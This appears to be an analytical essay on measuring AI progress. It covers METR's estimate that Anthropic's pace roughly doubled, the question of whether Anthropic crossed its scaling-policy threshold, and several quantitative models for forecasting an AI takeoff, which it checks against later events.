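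OpenAI has proposed a yardstick that doesn't need a collection of benchmarks. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested in November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

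$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of predictions. Lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model makes two predictions and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, its perplexity is 8, as if it had been choosing among 8 equally likely words each time.

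Perplexity has a clear unit, and developers can calculate it for old and new models on the same text. But equal reductions in perplexity aren't necessarily equal gains in ability. Human reaction time has the same drawback, since it correlates with intelligence but doesn't measure it in equal steps.

In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate with OpenAI. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build far more capable models. For the same reason, perplexity would probably have missed much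 of the 2024 acceleration, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Unlike outside analysts, METR had scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released and could ask the company's researchers what the scores meant. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published the assessment a week after finishing the work. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

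Anthropic could refuse individual requests. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records for their scores. But Brinsa also reports that METR got more access than it expected.

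The unreleased models were important for distinguishing a one-time jump in capability from faster progress. METR dated them by when most of Anthropic's staff could first use them, to put them on the same timeline as public models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone were compatible with a jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. Including the unreleased models made that explanation hard to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

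METR's estimates compare Anthropic's pace since October 2025 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, using the AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4× |
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks, as of October 2026 | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× not surprising |

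Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, so it made in one year the progress that would previously have taken nearly two. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in this figure because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the way METR constructed the scale. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. Unequal units therefore matter in practice, since the choice of scale can determine whether the pace appears to have nearly tripled or barely changed.

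Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for why the estimate is lower when it includes all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are, in which case the lower estimate would be the misleading one as a measure of Anthropic's progress.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) fitted other lines to METR's chart. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace matched the scores quite well. Starting the faster growth ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to affect research, raised that figure to 1.69. On this view, a larger model and a faster pace each explain part of the rise. dprkay suspects that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached double that old pace only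 recently. This is quite plausible, but the chart has too few models and too much noise to establish it.

METR's overall judgement of about 2 also depended on evidence it couldn't publish, and its team wasn't unanimous. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can check the calculation based on published scores, but not the evidence METR found most convincing.

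METR disclosed two possible conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures matter more than usual because outsiders can't repeat the analysis, but they don't suggest that the estimate is biased.

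### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a share of the increase in pace, not the share of research that AI does or the percentage by which progress would slow without it. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI would be making progress 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast.

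To reach its estimate, METR had to consider other causes that could bend the same line:

| Possible cause | METR's conclusion or evidence |
|---|---|
| Faster growth in training compute | Confidently ruled out, after reviewing internal compute data |
| One jump from a larger model | Hard to reconcile with scores from later internal models |
| Reinforcement learning and other changes in training | Non-AI factors probably played a large role in late 2025 |
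| More staff | Not ruled out, and one researcher called hiring probably the biggest factor |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Not ruled out as a source of overestimation |
| An unusually slow earlier period | Not ruled out as a source of overestimation |

Ruling out faster growth in training compute removes the simplest rival explanation. Anthropic's compute has been growing very quickly, but steady growth would produce steady progress, so compute could explain the bend only if its growth had sped up. However, METR's conclusion covers only training compute. A company can also speed up its research by giving its staff more chips for experiments, and Tadepalli's essay argues that this explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

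The most serious rival explanation is that Anthropic benefited from reasoning models late. nostalgebraist (2024) argued this in a long-running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, after METR published its findings. The industry's 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when a similar speed-up appeared in public ECI scores. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were much worse in 2024.

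This could also explain why METR's estimate falls when it includes other developers. Between March 2024 and October 2025, the period METR used as its baseline, OpenAI had mostly already sped up and Anthropic hadn't. Anthropic's later growth would therefore look dramatic compared with its own record but less so compared with the industry's. Anthropic's models also passed through similar scores in 2024 without a speedup, which is some evidence against an uneven scale as the explanation for OpenAI's bend.

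METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, because it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025. They disagree about why progress was still fast a year later, when METR thinks AI had become the main cause. But OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024, so a lasting fast pace isn't by itself evidence that AI is the cause. If agents were the main cause, one would also expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time, since its researchers use agents heavily, but nostalgebraist sees only one speed-up at each company.

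On the other hand, gains from reinforcement learning may be harder to sustain as companies devote more of their training compute to it. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of that compute may already be too high to double again. If so, something else must be keeping Anthropic's progress fast, and help from AI is the obvious candidate. But outsiders don't know the true share, so this argument is only suggestive.

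One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. This is direct evidence of a way AI could speed up progress, but not of how much it does. Another researcher said they favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the staff had no consensus on AI's share and that METR had no decisive evidence.

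The 80% figure is therefore a judgement, and METR says it is substantially uncertain. Readers have to trust METR on the internal compute data, the unnamed causes it weighed against AI, and the redacted metrics behind its conclusion. One reason to trust METR is that it kept control of its methods, and another is that it had criticised Anthropic's evidence on automated R&D in an earlier review. Even so, the published evidence is much stronger for the claim that Anthropic sped up than for the claim that AI was the main reason.

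### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires, roughly, a doubling of progress that plausibly comes in large part from AI. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic released a risk report covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low", but with less conviction than before, and that its best task-based tests had saturated. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (Benzinga, 2026) also describes growing uncertainty. In the public report, Anthropic was fairly definite that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

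METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2 and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that calling the result roughly 2 would have been more informative than calling it less than 2.

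That criticism is fair. The public statement agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to the threshold. A difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these figures. In its review of the report, METR considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's public position has moved since August. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. In early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. After METR's assessment came out, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to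 say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR found that the pace of progress had about doubled, ruled out faster growth in training compute, and judged that AI was the main cause. The policy's low standard of proof strengthens this argument. METR's 80% figure is more than enough to make AI a plausible cause, and because better models are coming, Anthropic might expect the pace to double even if it is slightly short of that now.

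METR's own numbers don't quite support this conclusion, however. The policy requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, as well as twice as fast as its best earlier pace. If AI accounts for 80% of any increase, the comparison works out as follows:

| Pace relative to the past | Pace without AI's contribution | How many times faster AI makes progress |
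|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| 2.7 | 1.34 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.1 |

On these assumptions, AI would double progress only once Anthropic's overall pace reached about 2.7 times its earlier pace. That figure is within METR's uncertainty range but well above its central estimate. The calculation could understate AI's effect, because AI was already helping a little during the baseline period. But if the baseline was unusually slow, progress may be less than twice as fast as Anthropic's best earlier pace.

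The policy also refers to capabilities in aggregate, whereas METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. METR's tests later in November gave more reason to doubt that aggregate capabilities improve in step with performance on well-specified tasks. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the tasks METR had added to test judgement. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests, wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. But a low score on such tasks doesn't show that progress on them is slow, and METR hasn't yet measured a trend for them to compare with the AECI.

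The threshold may well have been met if Anthropic expected its pace to keep rising, but there is a weaker case that it had already observed a sufficient doubling. METR's new time horizons don't settle whether the threshold was met. Their doubling time implies a pace only about 11% faster than on the old chart, but METR changed the tasks at the same time. The chart also covers the best models from any company, so Anthropic could have doubled its own pace without changing that trend nearly as much.

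## How forecasts of rapid takeoff are built

Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace of progress matters mostly because a doubling could be the beginning of a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. This could happen if faster progress produces AIs that are better at research, and those AIs speed up progress further. A takeoff is rapid if it takes months or a few years.

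A takeoff forecast needs a starting milestone, an ending milestone, and an estimate of the time between them. Some forecasts replace the ending milestone with a speedup, such as progress becoming three times as fast. When takeoff starts is a separate question from how long it lasts, so someone could expect it to begin in 2045 and last three months. Forecasts also depend on conditions that readers can easily miss, such as whether the supply of chips keeps growing and whether governments or companies deliberately slow progress.

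### A precise question

METR's August 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, shows how much work it takes to make such a forecast precise. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to estimate the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This would require progress to average at least three times its 2018–2024 pace.

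Suppose effective compute used to grow 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration of its own threshold. Over six years it would grow $9^6$, or about 530,000-fold. Matching that in two years would take an average of 729-fold growth a year. For example, growth at twice the old pace in 2027 and four times the old pace in 2028 would be enough, because it would equal 2 + 4 = 6 years of growth at the old pace.

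METR also had to define effective compute for models so far apart that no single benchmark can compare them. It asked how much more compute a developer would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's methods, with about three months to adapt those methods to the larger scale. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge whether two models were equally good, based on their economic value. Someone would have to convene such a panel to settle a close case.

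Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting took part, along with ten superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that physical compute was unlikely to grow much faster, and that improvements after pre-training were the most likely to accelerate.

METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, nearly the same, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Supposing only that AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would have changed both groups' forecasts little, since many participants already expected that by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts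 agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters doubted it even then.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences of an acceleration. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold acceleration. These percentages are weak evidence because there were only 18 participants, and some seem to have read the question differently. The question's wording is more useful because it separates whether progress will accelerate from what an acceleration would do to the world.

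### Returns to research

Most takeoff models include two opposing effects. Better software gives a company more or better AI researchers, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Eth and Davidson express the balance between these effects as one number. They assume that AI can already do all AI research and that the stock of chips is fixed. If progress still keeps accelerating, they call it a software intelligence explosion.

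Their toy example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the pair needs three months, so progress slows down. If it takes only 3 papers, they need a month and a half, so progress speeds up. If it takes 4, progress continues at the same pace, because two researchers write 4 papers in two months.

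In the general version, $r$ is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. A doubling of software means any improvement worth as much to research as running twice as many copies of the AI. With $S$ for software and $E$ for all the research effort so far,

$$S \propto E^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} \propto S$$

The second relation holds because the chips are fixed, so only better software can increase the research done each month. For $S$ to double, $E$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, which means that each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the last. Twice the workforce does it, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

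$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

If the first doubling takes a month, the next few go as follows:

| $r$ | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the first five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | The same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 30, 25, 20, 17, 14 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 |

When $r$ is 3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 82 days, which could not happen in practice. Eth and Davidson expect $r$ to fall towards zero as software approaches physical limits, but they see no reason to think that the first AI that can do all AI research would already be close to those limits.

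Takeoff can still be rapid if $r$ is below 1. At 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. The starting pace can matter even more than $r$. If $r$ were 0.9 but the first doubling took three days, there would be about 30 doublings in the first year, which Eth and Davidson equate to five years of progress at the pace of early 2025. So $r$ determines whether progress eventually speeds up or fades, but how far AI would get in a year also depends on the starting pace.

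#### Evidence for r

Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI does all the research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Its median estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems.

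Eth and Davidson adjust these figures for modern AI, raising them by up to a factor of two for scaffolding and post-training methods, and perhaps by another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency measures miss. This gives a range of roughly 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while researchers were also getting more chips. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming the stock of chips stays fixed and nobody intervenes.

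The adjustments are guesses, and an error of a factor of two would be more than enough to move $r$ from 1.4 to below 1. In the earlier equation for how ideas get harder to find, $r$ equals $\lambda/\beta$. The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues fits values of 1 for both, which puts $r$ exactly at the threshold of 1. The data are therefore compatible with either an explosion or progress that fades, so the estimate of 30% to 60% seems fair.

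Holding chips fixed is the most doubtful step, because a shortage of compute for experiments could slow research, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of this effect conflict. Eth and Davidson reply that small experiments can reveal things about large models, noting that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But they concede that each increase in chips let researchers find easy ideas that only work at the new scale. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would run out of these easy ideas, and past values of $r$ would be too high.

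A new method also has no effect until someone trains a model with it, and large training runs take months. Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into 8 months. On this reasoning, retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent it, as long as $r$ stays above 1 even after the company has used some of its gains to shorten runs.

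### From coding to research taste

Eth and Davidson begin at the point where AI does all of the research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) also covers the years before that point. It uses benchmark trends, whereas earlier models of the whole process, including one by Davidson, estimated the compute needed for human-level AI from the computing power of the human brain.

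The model starts with the automation of coding. The forecasters extend METR's time horizon trend and guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need. From these they work out how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires and when a company will have that much. Slower growth in chips, investment or staff pushes the date back, and AI's help with research brings it forward.

Once AI does all the coding, a company can set up experiments very quickly but soon runs short of chips to run them on. Further gains then depend on research taste. When AI matches the best human researchers at this too, the feedback loop can run without people. The model tracks five milestones:

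| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace a company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can do all AI R&D, with taste equal to the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Leads the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
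| Artificial superintelligence | Leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In the fastest simulated takeoffs, improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling of capability quicker than the last, without extra chips or further gains in coding. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. As before, gains must outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but here they come from better judgement rather than more AI researchers. In other simulations, taste improves too slowly to sustain the acceleration, and AI reaches superintelligence only when the company gets more chips.

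Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used the model to estimate a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and because AI companies with abundant labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Both are good reasons, but the 17-percentage-point increase in the three-year estimate is large and based on judgement rather than the model.

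#### How it differs from the models behind AI 2027

The models the group published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 had a similar outline. They extrapolated time horizons to find when AI would automate coding. For takeoff, the forecasters estimated how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortened each step according to how much AI would speed up the research. The December model joins the two parts, using the same equations for labour, chips and research taste throughout. It also assumes less help from AI before coding is fully automated, which is the main reason it gave later dates.

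Critics of the *AI 2027* models complained that curves with many adjustable parameters mostly reproduce the intuitions of whoever sets them. Some preferred to extrapolate METR's time horizon directly, because METR measured it without a forecast in mind. This approach also makes assumptions, though they are less visible. METR's tasks are well specified, so a forecaster still has to argue that AI able to do a year-long task of this kind could also choose and manage research projects.

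The forecasts also depend on the assumed shape of the time horizon curve. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so the forecasters reason that the trend must eventually become steeper than an exponential. One way to model this is to make each doubling of the horizon shorter than the last. If the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. With a 5% reduction instead, this takes 80 months.

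Strangely, this calculation doesn't use the present time horizon. An AI that can do one-hour tasks and an AI that can do one-week tasks would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day if their horizons were doubling equally fast. The shrinkage is also very hard to measure, because horizons can double faster for other reasons, such as a change in training methods or in METR's tasks.

The December model keeps a parameter of this kind. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project publishes the model as an interactive website, where readers can replace the steeper curve with an ordinary exponential. It acknowledges that only some of the model's parameter values come from data.

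The group had even less evidence about research taste when it built its model. The model requires estimates of how much more the best researchers get out of each experiment than typical ones do, and how quickly AI will move through and beyond that range. Nobody has seen a researcher twice as far above the best as the best are above the median, so the later milestones rely on extrapolating beyond the human range. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, trusted the model less for takeoff than for dates, but still considered it the best available.

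Tests of research taste have since supplied some data. By August 2026, one test had led Lifland to raise the estimated advantage of a top researcher over a median one from a factor of 3.7 to 4. The change is reassuringly small, but it concerns differences among humans, not taste better than any human's. In the same update, the group began to simulate the training runs that new methods require, which made its forecast takeoffs somewhat slower.

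### Models with fewer parameters

A model with 33 parameters, like the AI Futures Project's, can fit many futures, and it is hard to tell which guesses produce its results. METR's Thomas Kwa built a version with 8 parameters in about 15 hours. Its central quantity is $f$, the fraction of AI R&D tasks that AI can automate:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

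$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = v\,\ln\frac{C S}{E_{1/2}}$$

$S$ is now the efficiency of methods, $L$ is human labour and $C$ is compute. $E_{1/2}$ is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ measure the returns to labour and compute, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI automates a fraction $f$ of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so by Amdahl's law their effective labour is $L/(1-f)$, which is 100 times $L$ at 99% automation.

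The parameter $v$ sets how quickly greater capability turns into automation. Kwa guesses that $1/v$ is between 1.5 and 4.2, and that $f$ was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026. The midpoints of these ranges are 2.85 for $1/v$ and 0.375 for $f$. For $f$ to rise from 0.375 to 0.99, the left side of the second equation has to rise by about 5.1, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of $e^{5.1 \times 2.85}$, or roughly 2 million. In Kwa's model, methods improve 5-fold a year at the start and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate continued, 99% automation would arrive in the autumn of 2031.

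The full simulation, in which compute growth later slows and automation speeds up research, has a median in 2032. The simple calculation comes close to this, which suggests that the feedback loop doesn't drive the result. With Kwa's middle values, $\alpha$ is only about 0.2, so 100 times the labour multiplies research output by about 2.6, and most of the growth comes from compute. Kwa's model therefore roughly continues existing trends, which still leads to research output several hundred times today's by 2035.

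Kwa deliberately chose several assumptions that delay automation in the model. Time horizons don't grow faster than exponentially, AI never automates quite everything, and extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another. Even so, Kwa thinks superhuman AI researchers will appear before 2036 in any reasonable model unless progress stalls or people slow it down.

Having few parameters doesn't justify that confidence. In the simple calculation, changing $1/v$ from 1.5 to 4.2, both educated guesses, moves the date from the end of 2028 to the spring of 2034. Nobody can test the model on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025. One reader thought the model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040. Kwa puts little weight on the exact dates. The model also doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it can forecast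 when AI takes over research but not how quickly superintelligence would follow.

#### Three parameters

The AI Futures Project introduced an even shorter model in August 2026. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

$$U(t) - 1 = (U_0 - 1)\, 2^{\,t/D}$$

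$U_0$ is the present uplift and $D$ is the time in which the excess doubles. If the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of $U^*$, it arrives after

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19 \approx 4.25$ doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Changing one guess at a time gives:

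| Change | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The dates are fairly stable for inputs as different as an uplift of 4, the average in Anthropic's staff survey, and 1.04, near the bottom of the range from METR's second trial. Because the formula uses a logarithm, halving the present excess delays the date by only one doubling time. The required uplift is also easier to estimate than a required time horizon, which might be infinite.

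The doubling time is a bigger problem, because it comes largely from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift there rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 would have doubled about every two months. Correcting for the unusual jump at Mythos Preview gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt that growth was slower. Staff have probably come to exaggerate more as agents improved. If so, the true doubling time is longer and the forecast arrival date is too early.

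Kokotajlo also made forecasts from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave nearly the same date. He took this agreement as some reason for extra confidence. It is a weak reason because the same person guessed the parameters for all three methods, and the group acknowledged that it might have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

### Extrapolating from a measured acceleration

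In November 2026, Cotra started from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and so did not have to guess when AI would begin to accelerate research. If AI already makes researchers about 10 times as fast, better AI should soon make them faster still. Cotra concluded that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

A figure like this can come from simple arithmetic. Suppose Anthropic's pace doubled over the past year, and that it doubles again whenever its models improve by as much as they did in that year. At twice the speed, the same improvement takes six months. The next takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and so on, so all the remaining doublings fit into the next twelve months.

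This arithmetic works only if the pace rose steadily through the year, but METR's estimate is closer to an average. If Anthropic's pace jumped in late 2025 and then stayed level, there is no rising trend to extrapolate, and the coming year would bring two ordinary years' worth of progress. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, so this limitation is less an error than a reason not to treat the result as a central forecast.

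Some evidence suggests that AI's contribution has been rising. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's report that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, and in one analysis they assume that the figure was 1.2 in May. On that assumption, the excess over 1 grew 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. If it kept growing at that rate for another year, AI would make progress 9.6 times as fast by November 2027. But nobody has measured the May figure well enough to tell whether it was 1.2 or 1.4, and starting from 1.4, the same calculation gives 3.1.

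Kwa and Cotra start from different figures, probably mostly because they define the doubling differently. In July, Kwa guessed that overall R&D uplift would reach 2 when researchers were about 3.5 times as fast. At a labour exponent of 0.55, that speedup doubles research output, whereas Cotra's figure of 10 is the speedup needed to double progress in capabilities. A forecaster who confused the two doublings would start the extrapolation from the wrong place.

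Compounding could also stop. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted some of the evidence on this. The METR researchers who worked on the economists' paper about recursive self-improvement (METR, July 2026) list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out. A company could run short of data, or of compute for training, experiments, or running its AI researchers. AI could also become much better at AI R&D without improving as much at anything else. The researchers don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

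Lifland and colleagues checked whether other extrapolations agree. Most of these ignore any further speed-up from automation, so they don't need acceleration to compound:

| What they extrapolated | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's levels of automation | Late 2027 |
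| Gain in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |

These dates are closer together than one would expect from independent methods. The methods aren't fully independent, because nearly all of their inputs come from one company, and several are based on reports by its staff or models about their own work.

The group also combined the measurement with its full model by keeping only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Unlike the simple extrapolations, this method accounts for compounding and limited chips. But even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%, so the remaining simulations are atypical, and several of their guessed parameters may have unusual values at once. Requiring the simulations to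 match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well made the dates later, because it removed many of the runs in which AI was improving fastest.

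## How takeoff forecasts compare with what happened

Researchers can test a takeoff forecast before the predicted takeoff, because the forecast also implies values for earlier dates. For example, a model that predicts AI will automate all coding in early 2027 implies how much AI should speed up research in 2026, how long AI's time horizon should be, and how much revenue and compute the leading companies should have. If the real values are far lower, the forecast is too early or the model behind it is wrong. If they match, the evidence for the forecast is weaker, because values from 2026 only test the path to automated coding, not how fast AI would improve afterwards.

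*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April 2025, is the forecast with the most checkable detail. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In November 2025 the group added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for full coding automation was 2030. Events could therefore fall well behind the scenario without proving the group's own forecasts wrong.

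### AI 2027 against events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the first nine months of the scenario with what happened. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extended the comparison to mid-2026. Most of the table comes from these two gradings, and the last three rows use later data.

| *AI 2027*'s prediction | What happened | Events compared with the scenario |
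|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Behind |
| Computer-using agents appear in mid-2025, but few people use them | Much as predicted | On pace |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI, by October | Behind |
| Leading company's revenue at $18 billion a year in late 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0–2 months | A closer race |
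| China brings its AI projects together by mid-2026 | No sign of it | Didn't happen |
| Best Chinese models about 6 months behind in mid-2026 | About 7 months | On pace |
| Leading company secure against crime syndicates and insiders in 2026 | Probably not | Behind |
| Leading company's revenue at $55 billion a year in 2026 | At least $50 billion by July | Probably ahead |
| 80% time horizon of about 3 working weeks by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours, at 50% | Behind |
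| AI makes research on methods 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | 2.0 to 2.4 times at Anthropic, on METR's estimate | Ahead |

The revenue figure is inferred from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July, so at least one of them must have had at least $50 billion a year.

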